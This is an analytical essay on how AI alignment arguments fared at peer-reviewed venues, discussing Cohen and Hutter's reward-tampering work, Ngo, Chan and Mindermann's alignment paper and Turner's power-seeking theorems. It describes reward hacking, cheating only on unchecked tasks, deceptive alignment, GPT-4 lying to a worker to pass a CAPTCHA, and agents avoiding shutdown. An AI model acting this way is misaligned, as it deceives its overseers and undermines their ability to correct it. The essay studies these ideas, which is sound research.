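The central idea came from academic work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Marcus Hutter with discussing it in 2005, four years before LessWrong opened. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and he considered that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might manipulate or threaten them to increase it. He also wrote the *AI Magazine* paper with two co-authors. The 2014 work also credits Dewey (2011) with the point that reinforcement-learning agents may alter their surroundings to increase their reward, whether or not this achieves human goals.

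Everitt, Hutter and colleagues then analysed the problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. They used causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by interfering with its own reward. In one hypothetical case, an agent that is supposed to learn whether people want it to gather rocks or diamonds finds that it can get more reward by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reviewed the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, and designed a variant that learns not to.

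The *AI Magazine* paper's conclusion about extinction was familiar on the forums, but its reasoning about reward had a 17-year academic history, and one of its authors had been involved at the start. It therefore wasn't a forum post rewritten for referees, who could compare it with earlier papers in a notation they knew. Its publication is fairly good evidence that AAAI's magazine didn't reject the subject out of hand, but weaker evidence that venues could have reviewed arguments whose only earlier literature was on LessWrong.

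### Where to submit, and a paper nobody has written

Cohen named four venues as especially likely to find competent and receptive reviewers for work on existential safety: the large general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, the philosophy journal *Synthese*, and *AI Magazine*. He also suggested looking up where AI safety researchers had already published.

Cohen's list doesn't include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the conferences that critics of peer review tend to have in mind, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. An author could get poor reviews from NeurIPS and good ones from *Synthese*. But the capacity claim covers existing venues in general, and if Cohen's list was right in 2023, an author who gave up after considering only the big machine-learning conferences did so too soon.

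He then challenged the field to examine one of its own beliefs. Researchers had argued in refereed work that advanced reinforcement learners would, under certain conditions, very likely kill everyone, and had made similar but more modest claims in academic books. He asked for a refereed paper or academic book that argued the same about systems trained only to imitate human behaviour. He thought none existed because such systems probably wouldn't kill everyone, and because AI safety researchers had never demanded enough rigour on the point.

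The intuition on his side is that people hardly ever set out to kill everyone, so a system that does what a person would do should hardly ever do so either. In the *AI Magazine* paper, Cohen and his co-authors had listed imitation learning among the approaches to avoiding the reward problem, though they had concerns about every approach they discussed. A critic has to explain why a good imitation would differ so disastrously from the original. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests one possible explanation, that a system with an unintended goal might behave as its trainers want for the time being, but it doesn't argue that imitators would probably kill everyone.

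Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. A paper about today's large language models wouldn't necessarily meet it, because companies train these models to imitate human text and then train them further with rewards. The argument would have to work without the reward training.

The lack of a peer-reviewed paper defending a belief is only weak evidence that the belief is false. Cohen thought that much of the AI safety community had largely abandoned peer review, particularly for its core beliefs. If he was right, papers defending true beliefs would be missing too. He proposed setting up prediction markets on whether particular claims would later be defended in a high-quality refereed venue, a test that needn't wait for the papers.

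### What the commenters said

Many commenters agreed with much of the post. Aaron Gertler, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought people generally shouldn't take forum posts as seriously as refereed papers in top journals, though he found the quality of posts too varied to say much about them as a group.

Others doubted that the popularity of peer review is good evidence of its quality. One commenter pointed out that academics themselves criticise the system and that it developed before modern tools for communication and search. Cohen asked what the alternative was, and compared the critics to a revolutionary who lists democracy's faults without describing a better government. Ben Millwood answered that an institution can spread without achieving its stated purpose. He argued that the spread of peer review would be evidence of its quality only if something connected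 the two, for instance if people could easily try better systems and replace it, and he saw no such mechanism. This is a good reply to the argument from deference, but it doesn't affect the counterexample, because *AI Magazine* accepted the paper regardless of why peer review spread.

Another commenter argued against Cohen's faith in large groups by citing Mannes (2014), who found in simulations and 90 existing datasets that crowds of five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate judgments. This result is a better argument for peer review than against it, because editors try to recruit a few knowledgeable judges. But the judges have to be knowledgeable, and the capacity claim is that editors could not find such people.

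Some readers were more worried about how long peer review would take than about whether venues could review the work. One thought the real disagreement was over how soon advanced AI would arrive and whether peer review would slow the work too much. Another suggested that urgent reports could be published quickly and trusted less, while less urgent work went through review.

### The theorem that the forum ignored

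The sharpest exchange was about a theorem that Cohen gave as an example of good refereed work the forums had overlooked. He had published it at a leading conference on AI theory, and it concerned an agent that learns partly from a human mentor. He wrote that when one of the agent's parameters is high enough, the agent won't aim to kill everyone but will still reach at least human-level intelligence. The Alignment Forum post about the theorem had 22 upvotes and one comment.

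Rubi J. Hudson, who had put another of Cohen's papers on a syllabus and wanted to see more work like it, thought the summary oversold the result. Hudson read the theorem as holding only if someone can build an agent that reasons in a particular way, the agent's initial set of beliefs includes the right ones, and the mentor has access to the truth about the world. Hudson called it a typical academic failing to make a problem tractable with assumptions that leave the result much less relevant.

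Cohen answered that the initial set of hypotheses could be as large as anyone liked, as long as it contained the truth. He flatly denied the point about the mentor, saying the mentor could be a two-year-old or a corpse. A useless mentor would only make the guarantee about the agent's performance less impressive. Hudson added a note acknowledging that Cohen disputed the point, but Hudson still maintained that the system is only as safe as its mentor. Cohen replied that, according to one of his corollaries, the agent won't aim to kill everyone even if the mentor would. A separate safety theorem is interesting only if the mentor acts safely, but the mentor needn't be able to say what safety is.

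On the forum page *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, Cohen asks Hudson whether this is a satisfactory answer, and no reply follows. In a comment on the same page, he describes an agent with the same guarantee and concedes that it is intractable in its current form, depends on the truth being among its hypotheses and might need an enormously long training period. He regards these as problems for computer scientists, not flaws in the underlying idea.

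Cohen seems to have had the stronger argument about the mentor, since he could point to a numbered result and Hudson didn't challenge the proof. Cohen was baffled that readers had voted Hudson's comment to the top. But Hudson was asking what anyone can learn from the theorem about systems that people could build, and a conference's approval of the mathematics doesn't settle that. A third commenter observed that Cohen had at least stated his assumptions, whereas equally strong ones go unstated in most work. The exchange took place years after the conference accepted the paper, and only because Cohen had complained about the silence.

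### What readers lose without referees

The philosopher David Thorstad made a different case in an essay on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, on 24 June 2023. He was interested in what readers can rely on when nobody has refereed an argument, more than in whether venues could have judged it. Most readers of a specialised paper can't check whether it is sound or adds anything to what experts already know, but refereeing lets them rely on the judgment of people who can.

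In his account, this works because editors choose specialist reviewers, act on their reports before publication and withhold their names from the author, so reviewers can be blunt without fear of retaliation. Forum comments have none of these safeguards.

Even commissioned reviews can lack these safeguards. Thorstad's example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work in effective altruism and sometimes paid experts to review its reports. It tended to tell authors who the reviewers were, which gave reviewers who wanted to stay on good terms with the foundation a reason to soften their criticism. Thorstad had never heard of it scrapping a report after bad reviews, and asked in a forum comment how an organisation would respond to negative peer reviews. The journal that adamShimi proposed in 2021 would also have named its referees, but its editors could have rejected papers.

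Cohen appealed to convention, while Thorstad offered some evidence that refereeing works. In a survey by Mark Ware, 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last paper. Li and Agha (2015) found that among funded medical research projects, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals later drew more citations if referees had recommended them more strongly.

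These results show that reviewers in established fields can pick out work that their colleagues will use. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because a well-cited paper may just suit the fashions that referees share. Medicine and economics also have plenty of specialists, so the results don't show how well referees would judge work on a subject that few academics had studied.

Thorstad thought skipping review also lost the writers readers. Scholars who see confident claims about human extinction from people without the usual credentials or publications tend to conclude that the work isn't worth reading. Some stop reading when they find mistakes about their own fields. The more surprising a claim is, the more its author needs some independent mark of quality to be taken seriously. In *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, which opened the series, he granted that blogs and podcasts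 are more accessible and that his own blog was largely unvetted. He estimated that a blog post took him about four hours and a paper about four months, and he advised readers to study the academic literature on peer review instead of his post about it.

Thorstad also suggested a less flattering reason why so much of this writing stayed out of journals. He wrote that scholars think some of it is quite good but much of it would never have survived refereeing. If they are right, venues could have reviewed the work and would have rejected much of it. But Thorstad didn't show where a referee would have rejected individual alignment arguments. He also assumed that an editor could find specialists with doctorates and publications on the subject. An editor who received a paper on reward tampering in 2022 could have asked people who had been publishing on it for years, but one who received a paper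 on learned optimisation in 2019 would have had far fewer people to ask.

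## One position paper, rejected in 2023 and accepted in 2024

On 11 August 2022 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a report called *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the EA Forum. He wrote it for people who knew machine learning, and argued that training an advanced AI system could give it goals its makers never intended. ICML rejected a later version in 2023, apparently for being too speculative, and ICLR published the paper in 2024. The title stayed the same, and dated versions survive from before and after the rejection, so we can see much of what changed.

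### The rejection

Before the report, Ngo had published a version of the argument in 2020, and Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, had published hers earlier in 2022. Ngo borrowed her method of following an imaginary AI system through its training. He thought most earlier accounts had stated the danger as abstract principles, and he wanted to describe how it could arise in the kind of neural network that people were already training. The argument began on forums, but Ngo had translated it into the language of machine learning before it was submitted to any conference.

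Ngo also put the report on arXiv under his name alone. Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford later joined him as co-authors, and the three submitted the paper to ICML.

Ngo described the outcome on Twitter in late April 2023. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a Reddit group that mocks the community around LessWrong, quotes him. He said ICML allowed position papers but found this paper's main concerns too "speculative", which made it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". This is one side's summary of the decision, quoted second-hand by people who were pleased with the rejection.

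A friendlier writer on the EA Forum, who had shown Mindermann a draft, added that the reviewers had liked the paper and that the chair had overruled them. If so, ICML's reviewers could follow the argument and thought it good enough to publish. The chair objected to the type of paper. That would mean the venue was unwilling to publish conceptual work, and it would count against the claim that the venue lacked people who could judge it.

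ICML's rules allowed either decision. According to the Reddit thread, the conference accepted theoretical or empirical papers and judged their results on how far they had been objectively established "and/or" on their potential scientific and technological impact. The reason Ngo reported resembles the first criterion. A chair who gave more weight to the second could have accepted a paper that established little but might redirect a lot of research. The Reddit poster thought the paper failed both tests, arguing that a claim that is neither theoretical nor empirical can't have any demonstrable potential. That reasoning is too hasty, since people often judge the potential of a hypothesis before anyone has tested it.

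### What the paper argues

The version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that ICLR published (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) starts from the way companies were training chatbots. A company first trains a large neural network to predict text and perhaps other data. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, it collects people's judgments of the network's behaviour, builds a reward function from them, and trains the network further to earn a high reward. The paper examines what would go wrong if somebody used the same method to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of mental tasks.

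Their first worry is that people reward what looks good to them. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how people assign it. A system rewarded for profitable trading might manipulate the market, and one rewarded for scientific discoveries might falsify its data.

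Supervisors can catch crude cheating and penalise it. Cheating becomes harder to catch once the system has what Cotra called situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as that people are training it and what they look for. It can then behave well most of the time and cheat only where it expects nobody to notice.

To see why training would favour this, suppose supervisors check 900 of 1,000 tasks carefully and skim the other 100. Honest work earns one point per task, an undetected cheat earns two, and a detected cheat earns nothing. An honest system scores 1,000, and one that cheats on everything scores 200. But a system that can tell which tasks the supervisors will skim, and cheats only on those, scores 1,100, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores highest. Each penalty also gives the system information about which cheats supervisors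 can detect, so when supervisors find fewer cheats, they can't tell whether the system has become more honest or better at avoiding detection.

The second part of the argument is about the system's goals. A system in an unfamiliar setting may fail because it is incompetent there, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. The paper's example of competent pursuit of the wrong goal is an agent that researchers rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it did not need.

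This distinction matters because improving a system's abilities fixes the first kind of failure but can worsen the second. For example, a planner might have two learned parts. One, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state, s_t, from the previous state and action. The other, p(r_t | s_t), estimates the reward, r_t, in that state. If the reward estimates are biased, better state predictions make the planner better at reaching the wrong states.

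Most neural networks don't divide neatly into two parts like this, so the authors offer a broader definition of having a goal. A network plans towards its own goals if it represents outcomes it could influence and which courses of action would lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours. They call it an open question how far existing networks do this. Their evidence includes a capture-the-flag program with individual neurons that responded to events such as the loss of its flag, and studies in which networks appeared to plan ahead without being programmed to.

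"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" argues that an AGI's goals will probably be broad, because a system that copes with many new tasks must have learned concepts that apply beyond its training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French, perhaps because "follow instructions" is easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". An AGI's goals could likewise extend to longer periods and more ambitious projects than it met in training.

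The authors give three reasons why such a goal might be the wrong one:

- If supervisors share a false belief, the system earns more by convincing them than by telling the truth, and may learn to value being convincing.
- It may fix on the reward signal itself, which is the possibility that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had analysed in *AI Magazine*.
- Some things, such as acquiring resources, help with so many tasks that training could reinforce them until the system seeks them for their own sake.

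The final part uses instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with a broad goal has reason to seek power. If the system also understands its own training, it gains by appearing well behaved for now. Suppose training rewards action A while the system's own goal favours action B. A short-sighted system does B immediately and loses reward, so training alters it until it does A. A far-sighted system does A throughout training, which can leave its bad goal intact, and switches to B once it is in use. This strategy, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, works only if the system can tell training from real use.

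They expect such a system to gain power at people's expense, partly because people would use their own power to stop it. They conclude that deploying one would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could predict what it would do.

A reviewer could question much of this without new data. The InstructGPT example supports both sides, because the behaviour that spread from English to French was obedience, which OpenAI wanted. Ngo had asked in the forum report why good goals wouldn't generalise as well as bad ones. He answered that a good goal has to be robust enough to block every harmful plan the system thinks of, which becomes harder as the system gets better at planning. That is a reason to expect trouble from a very capable system that is already looking for ways to gain power, but it gives less reason to expect that a system would look for them in the first place.

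The EA Forum writer who had heard about the chair's veto made the related point that seeking power is only as dangerous as the goal behind it is ambitious. A good parent wants money to look after the children but doesn't want unlimited money, and an AI system that runs a supermarket chain could want profits in the same limited way. The paper's argument therefore depends on AI systems having goals far broader than most people's. The paper supports this assumption by analogy with evolution, since people evolved to seek the approval of those around them and some now seek the approval of millions. The writer found evidence from a single species suggestive but not convincing, which seems fair.

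These objections all concern whether one step follows from another, and someone with no special knowledge of the forums could raise them. Machine-learning reviewers would also know much of the paper's material well, such as the claw, the keys and the way penalties shape behaviour. They would have to judge an extrapolation from systems they understand to systems that didn't exist.

### What the authors changed

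Ngo, Chan and Mindermann posted a version on arXiv on 1 September 2023, about four months after the rejection. It falls between the original report and the version that ICLR published.

| | August 2022 | September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Ngo | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann |
| Description of itself | report | position paper | position paper |
| Structure | three phases of training | three properties of a system, with a diagram | the same three properties and diagram |
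| Tests of language models by the authors | a question to GPT-3, in a footnote | tests of GPT-4 | tests of GPT-4 |
| Loss of human control | in the main text | in the abstract | details in an appendix, absent from the abstract |

Ngo's original report forecast three phases of AI development. AI systems would first learn to plan, then come to understand their training and deceive their supervisors. Finally, they would become too capable for people to supervise, even with help from other AI systems, which might collude with the systems being supervised. He opened by arguing that AGI could be close enough to worry about, citing a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was 2059. He also pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', while engineers regularly triple the size of neural networks.

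The main text of the ICLR paper omits the original's survey and discussion of chimpanzees, and its argument no longer relies on collusion between AI systems. It treats AGI as a hypothetical and discusses how current training methods would affect it. A reviewer who thought AGI was a century away would have had trouble with the first pages of the original, but could accept the ICLR paper's setup for the sake of argument.

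The ICLR version is also more cautious, though not consistently. Ngo had written that "misaligned goals will consistently lead to the highest reward" once systems understood their training. The ICLR abstract says that systems "could" learn to deceive and to pursue such goals. Its introduction still says that AGIs trained with human feedback "will likely" plan towards misaligned goals, which is close to what Ngo had believed from the start.

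Both later versions defend reasoning about dangers that nobody has observed or formalised, on the grounds that researchers can't check what a neural network will do by inspecting it, new abilities may appear with little warning, and rapid progress leaves less time to respond. Ngo had made a similar case in 2022, writing that scientists worked with vague concepts of energy and fitness long before they could define them precisely.

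The ICLR version adds a sentence to this defence. It begins "As a note for this reviewed manuscript" and explains that the paper mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings, as ICLR position papers typically do. It reads like an answer to a reviewer who had asked where the new results were, though we can't be sure without the reviewers' reports. The authors evidently thought the point needed explaining, and ICLR accepted the paper with that explanation.

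The most obvious additions are tests of GPT-4. Other researchers had written questions to test whether language models knew about their own design and training, but their results were inconclusive. GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly. Ngo and his co-authors also showed it news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It classified them all correctly. When they removed the explicit dates, it used clues in the text to work out which articles were too recent.

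These results support little of the argument beyond its claim that a model can apply facts about itself. A model that knows roughly when its training data ends can recognise a more recent news story, but telling a realistic test from real use is far harder. The authors acknowledged that they had tested only whether GPT-4 could spot text that didn't fit its training data. Neither test provides evidence about whether a model has goals or would hide them.

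These experiments take up only a few lines of the main text, so a reviewer is unlikely to have accepted the paper for them alone. ICLR's reviewers therefore had to judge mainly the argument.

The ICLR version also gives less prominence to the most alarming part of the argument. The earlier abstract included a plan to outline how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The Reddit thread reported a joke that this sentence hadn't improved the paper's chances. The sentence was still in the abstract in September 2023, but the ICLR abstract leaves it out, and the discussion of how AI systems might take control is in an appendix. The introduction now uses the phrase "hypothesized large-scale tail risks", where Ngo had warned in 2022 of "potentially catastrophic consequences". But the conclusion is still easy to find. The introduction cites writers who think misaligned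 AI could threaten civilisation, and the risk of deploying power-seeking AGIs is still described as unacceptable in the main text.

The rejection can't explain all of these changes. The abstract that people were mocking in April 2023 already said "we", so Ngo had co-authors by then and they had begun to rewrite the text. The GPT-4 tests must have come after the submission, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and ICML's deadline was in January. We can't tell whether the authors made some of the other changes before or after they heard from ICML.

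The core of the argument changed little. The August 2022 report already contained the claw, the market manipulation, the system that learns which misbehaviour people will notice, and the appeal to instrumental convergence, and it cited much of the same machine-learning research. The material removed was mostly the forecast around the argument, including Ngo's view that things would probably turn out this way by default.

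### A better paper, a changed field or luck

The simplest explanation for the acceptance is that the paper improved. By 2024 it had a clearer structure, definitions specific enough to dispute, more evidence, and long endnotes defending individual claims. The takeover scenarios, which were easy to criticize, had moved to an appendix. But if Ngo's account of the rejection is accurate, ICML had wanted objectively established technical work, and the authors added very little of that. They told ICLR's readers that new empirical or theoretical findings weren't their main contribution. So ICLR accepted the same kind of paper that ICML had rejected, though a better one.

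The field had also changed by the time ICLR reviewed the paper. ChatGPT can't fully explain the different decisions, because OpenAI released it in November 2022, about two months before ICML's deadline, and ICML's reviewers had probably been using it for months when they read the paper. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other prominent AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By the autumn, when ICLR's reviewers got the paper, it was harder to call the subject fringe, even for somebody who thought the signatories were wrong.

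This explanation overlaps with the first, because new models also provided better evidence. During OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, an early version reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot, and told a human worker it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Other studies from 2023 found that language models trained with human feedback told users what they wanted to hear. In 2022 Ngo had only a hint of this. When he asked GPT-3 how it would answer a question about the first Moon landing if a conspiracy theorist were scoring the answer, it chose the answer that nobody had ever landed there. The paper therefore improved partly because there was better evidence to cite, which rewriting in January 2023 could not have supplied.

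Luck alone may explain the different decisions. Conference decisions vary a good deal when different people judge the same paper, and there was a concession in the Reddit thread that ICML acceptance can be a "crapshoot" even for good research. If the report of a veto is right, one chair decided the outcome, and another might have sided with the reviewers. The reason given for the veto was that speculative papers don't belong at ICML. A chair who believes that will turn down the next speculative paper too, so the luck was in which chair handled this one.

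One rejection followed by one acceptance is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose the paper and the field stayed the same, and ICML and ICLR each had a 30% chance of accepting it. The probability of a rejection and then an acceptance would be 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If better writing or a friendlier field had doubled ICLR's chance of accepting the later version to 60%, the probability would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The sequence is only twice as likely if something improved, so someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now favor improvement by two to one. Authors usually resubmit a rejected paper somewhere, so we should also expect to see this sequence often.

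Comparing two conferences is also difficult. The authors described position papers as a familiar type at ICLR, and ICLR's area chairs may have been more relaxed about them than ICML's, even in the same month. To separate the effect of the venue from that of the year, we would need to know how ICML would have treated the revised paper.

The paper kept nearly all of its argument, added only small experiments, and was accepted at ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, about a year and a half after it first appeared on a forum. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such venues couldn't review conceptual alignment work in 2023, unless ICLR's reviewers accepted the paper without understanding it. The case is consistent with the complaint that a good conceptual paper could be rejected because somebody in charge didn't want that kind of paper. It also fits the complaint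 that review takes too much time and effort, since the argument was much the same after two rounds.

### Separate tracks for position papers

In 2024 ICML gave position papers their own track, so they no longer competed with technical papers on technical criteria. NeurIPS did the same in 2025. ICLR published Ngo's paper as an ordinary conference paper, so neither track explains why it was accepted after its earlier rejection, but both show that the big conferences became more willing to consider position papers.

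In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) described how they ran the conference's first such track. They wanted papers that would start a productive discussion on timely topics where the community's input was needed. They desk-rejected 140 of 657 submissions (21%), leaving about 517 for reviewers. People did all the screening without AI tools and looked at every desk-rejected paper a second time.

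Engelhardt and Gorman desk-rejected papers if they had trouble understanding the argument, if the formatting was wrong, or if the title didn't express the position. They also rejected what they called semi-technical papers, which urged the community to adopt the authors' own technique and offered benchmark results as evidence. They thought technical reviewers were better placed to judge these. Their reasons for desk rejection had little to do with whether a paper was speculative.

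An author could therefore get a desk rejection in 2025 for relying on the sort of evidence that ICML had reportedly found lacking in 2023. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo and his co-authors, would probably have avoided this because it didn't promote a technique. Its title would have been a problem because it doesn't state the paper's position, but they could easily have changed it.

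The track also had trouble with consistency. Engelhardt and Gorman admitted that the criteria were more subjective than their community was used to, and apologised for giving rejected authors only a few terse notes. After some authors complained, the organisers debated intensely and sent a few of the rejected papers to reviewers. They were also considering a public appeals process. So an author with a conceptual argument no longer had to persuade a chair that position papers belonged at the conference, but still depended on a few people's judgment of what was clear and timely.

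Under these criteria, a reviewer can reasonably recommend a paper while rejecting its conclusion, because a paper can be wrong and still start a useful discussion. Acceptance may be enough for someone who wants the community to take an idea seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the reviewers checked each step, which critics of the venues doubted they could do. AAAI's special track on alignment for its 2026 conference addressed a different obstacle by inviting papers on a subject rather than papers of a particular form.

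Submissions to the NeurIPS track grew quickly. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of that year's submissions, for breaking the track's rule on the use of AI. Another 123 papers risked desk rejection unless their authors could show that people had contributed substantially. The percentages imply about 970 submissions, nearly 50% more than in 2025. The organisers relied on a detection model, and said they had run several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives. Under arXiv's new rule, people who write position papers need an acceptance more than Ngo did in 2022, and they have to compete for reviewers' attention with more papers that took little effort to write.

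ICML has since given its Outstanding Position Paper Award to a criticism of alignment research itself, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026). Ball and Hackemann examined the main stages at which developers shape a model's behaviour, from choosing its training data and teaching it people's preferences to filtering its outputs. They argued that a government could use the same methods at each stage to suppress information or manipulate what people believe. In their ICML slides, they claimed that such misuse was already happening and called for independent benchmarks of political bias and suppressed information, though they still considered alignment research essential.

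This paper rests on analysis, and its award shows that ICML was willing to reward such work three years after rejecting the paper by Ngo and his co-authors. But reviewers could compare the newer paper's claims with existing methods and governments. To assess the argument that future AI systems will hide their goals and seek power, they have to judge systems that nobody has built, and ICML had reportedly called that argument speculative.

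## Forum arguments accepted as theorems and experiments

Ngo and his co-authors asked referees to judge an argument itself. Before them, several alignment researchers had turned part of an informal argument into a theorem or an experiment, which conference reviewers routinely check. It's harder to establish which premises of the informal argument those reviewers judged.

### Power-seeking becomes a theorem

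Instrumental convergence was published long before anyone proved a version of it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, conjectured in 2008 that goal-directed AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom published his statement of the thesis in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, and forum writers relied on it for years. In 2019, well-known AI researchers argued about it publicly. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote the article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and in a related debate Zador argued that killing all humans would be the best strategy in very few scenarios.

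Zador's claim was about how often an action would be optimal, which can be studied mathematically. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, tried to do this for power-seeking in general. In December 2019 he put a paper on arXiv and explained it in a forum post. The theorem was therefore closer to a draft paper shared on the forum than to a forum post turned into a paper, although the idea behind it was much older.

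Forum readers found a mistake before any conference accepted the paper. Turner's post had claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his results, and he amended the post. A year later, after spending several hundred hours extending the theorems and revising the paper, he announced a complete rewrite of the post in *2019 review rewrite*. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published the final version of the paper at NeurIPS. Shah was a co-author, as was Andrew Critch, whose criticism had also led Turner to change the text.

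### How the proof works

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action takes the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. When γ is 0, the optimal policy depends only on the reward one step ahead, and when γ is 1, it depends only on the average reward in the long run.

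Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button leads to one end state, which represents being switched off. The right button leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to any of three other end states. Once in an end state, the agent stays there and keeps collecting that state's reward. Suppose also that each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 1 heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it and three are on the right, so pressing the right button is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99%.

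This agent goes right because more of the states it might be rewarded for reaching are there, not because it values survival as such. If γ were 0, it would compare only the rewards of the off state and the junction, and it would go right with probability 1/2.

Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

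Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect from state s, with later rewards counting for less, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so the off state has power 1/2 and the junction has power 3/4. The junction's power equals the probability of going right only by coincidence. If the left button led to two end states instead of one, the probability would fall to 3/5, but the junction's power would still be 3/4.

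Early versions of the main theorems depended on random rewards, which nobody gives AI systems. The final version starts with any reward function and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards among the states. Suppose the function gives 1 to the off state and 0 to the other five states in the example, which are the start, the junction and the three end states on the right. Reassigning the rewards can put the 1 on any of the six states. The agent should go left in one case and right in three. In the other two, the 1 is on a state that the agent only passes through, so both buttons are equally good for an agent with γ = 1.

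The proof starts with any reward function for which left is strictly better. Swapping the reward of the off state with that of one particular end state on the right makes right strictly better. This pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so left can never have a majority.

The general theorem is about where an agent with γ = 1 ends up. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes that could be best, then for most reward functions the agent will do at least as well in the larger set. "Most" means at least half of the reassignments that favour one set over the other. The three-to-one margin above comes from counting in a small example. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million such copies would guarantee a stronger tendency than one copy would.

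"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its theorems to shutdown by treating it as a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, a ghost sends the player to one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

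The shutdown result depends on several conditions:

- the world has finitely many states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in;
- the agent follows an optimal policy;
- it cares about its long-run average reward;
- the environment has the right symmetry, which irregular randomness can destroy;
- being switched off is one state among many, and the agent can't leave it.

Turner and his co-authors acknowledged that this agent differs from real ones. They wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that designers try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. They also wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise.

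An optimal agent won't always take the more powerful position. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner's everyday example on the forum was that going to an airport gives most travellers more options, but someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere has no reason to stop there first.

A forum commenter raised a more fundamental problem. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears if the description of the world includes a log of every button the agent has pressed, and a switched-off agent can keep pressing buttons that no longer do anything. Each log then makes a different "off" state, so an agent that has been switched off can reach as many states as one that hasn't. Turner agreed that anyone could rewrite an environment this way and that instrumental convergence wouldn't apply to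 the result.

The theorem was supposed to hold for most goals, whatever they were. One could reasonably reply that no designer would reward a machine based on which dead buttons it had pressed, but that reply relies on knowing what sort of goals real systems have.

### Two kinds of review

An earlier version of the power-seeking paper had already gone to NeurIPS in 2020. By Turner's account, two reviewers were very positive and largely persuaded, while a third was very negative and pointed out real shortcomings, which he then fixed. So the conference already had at least one reviewer whose criticism could improve a paper on power-seeking.

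NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021, along with 2,333 others from 9,122 submissions, according to the unofficial count in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Venue Overview*. When a reviewer asked about the word "most", the authors replied that the space of all probability distributions over reward functions has no equivalent of the uniform distribution, so they couldn't simply measure what share of it favoured power-seeking. A later forum post, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, repeats this reply and explains why it matters.

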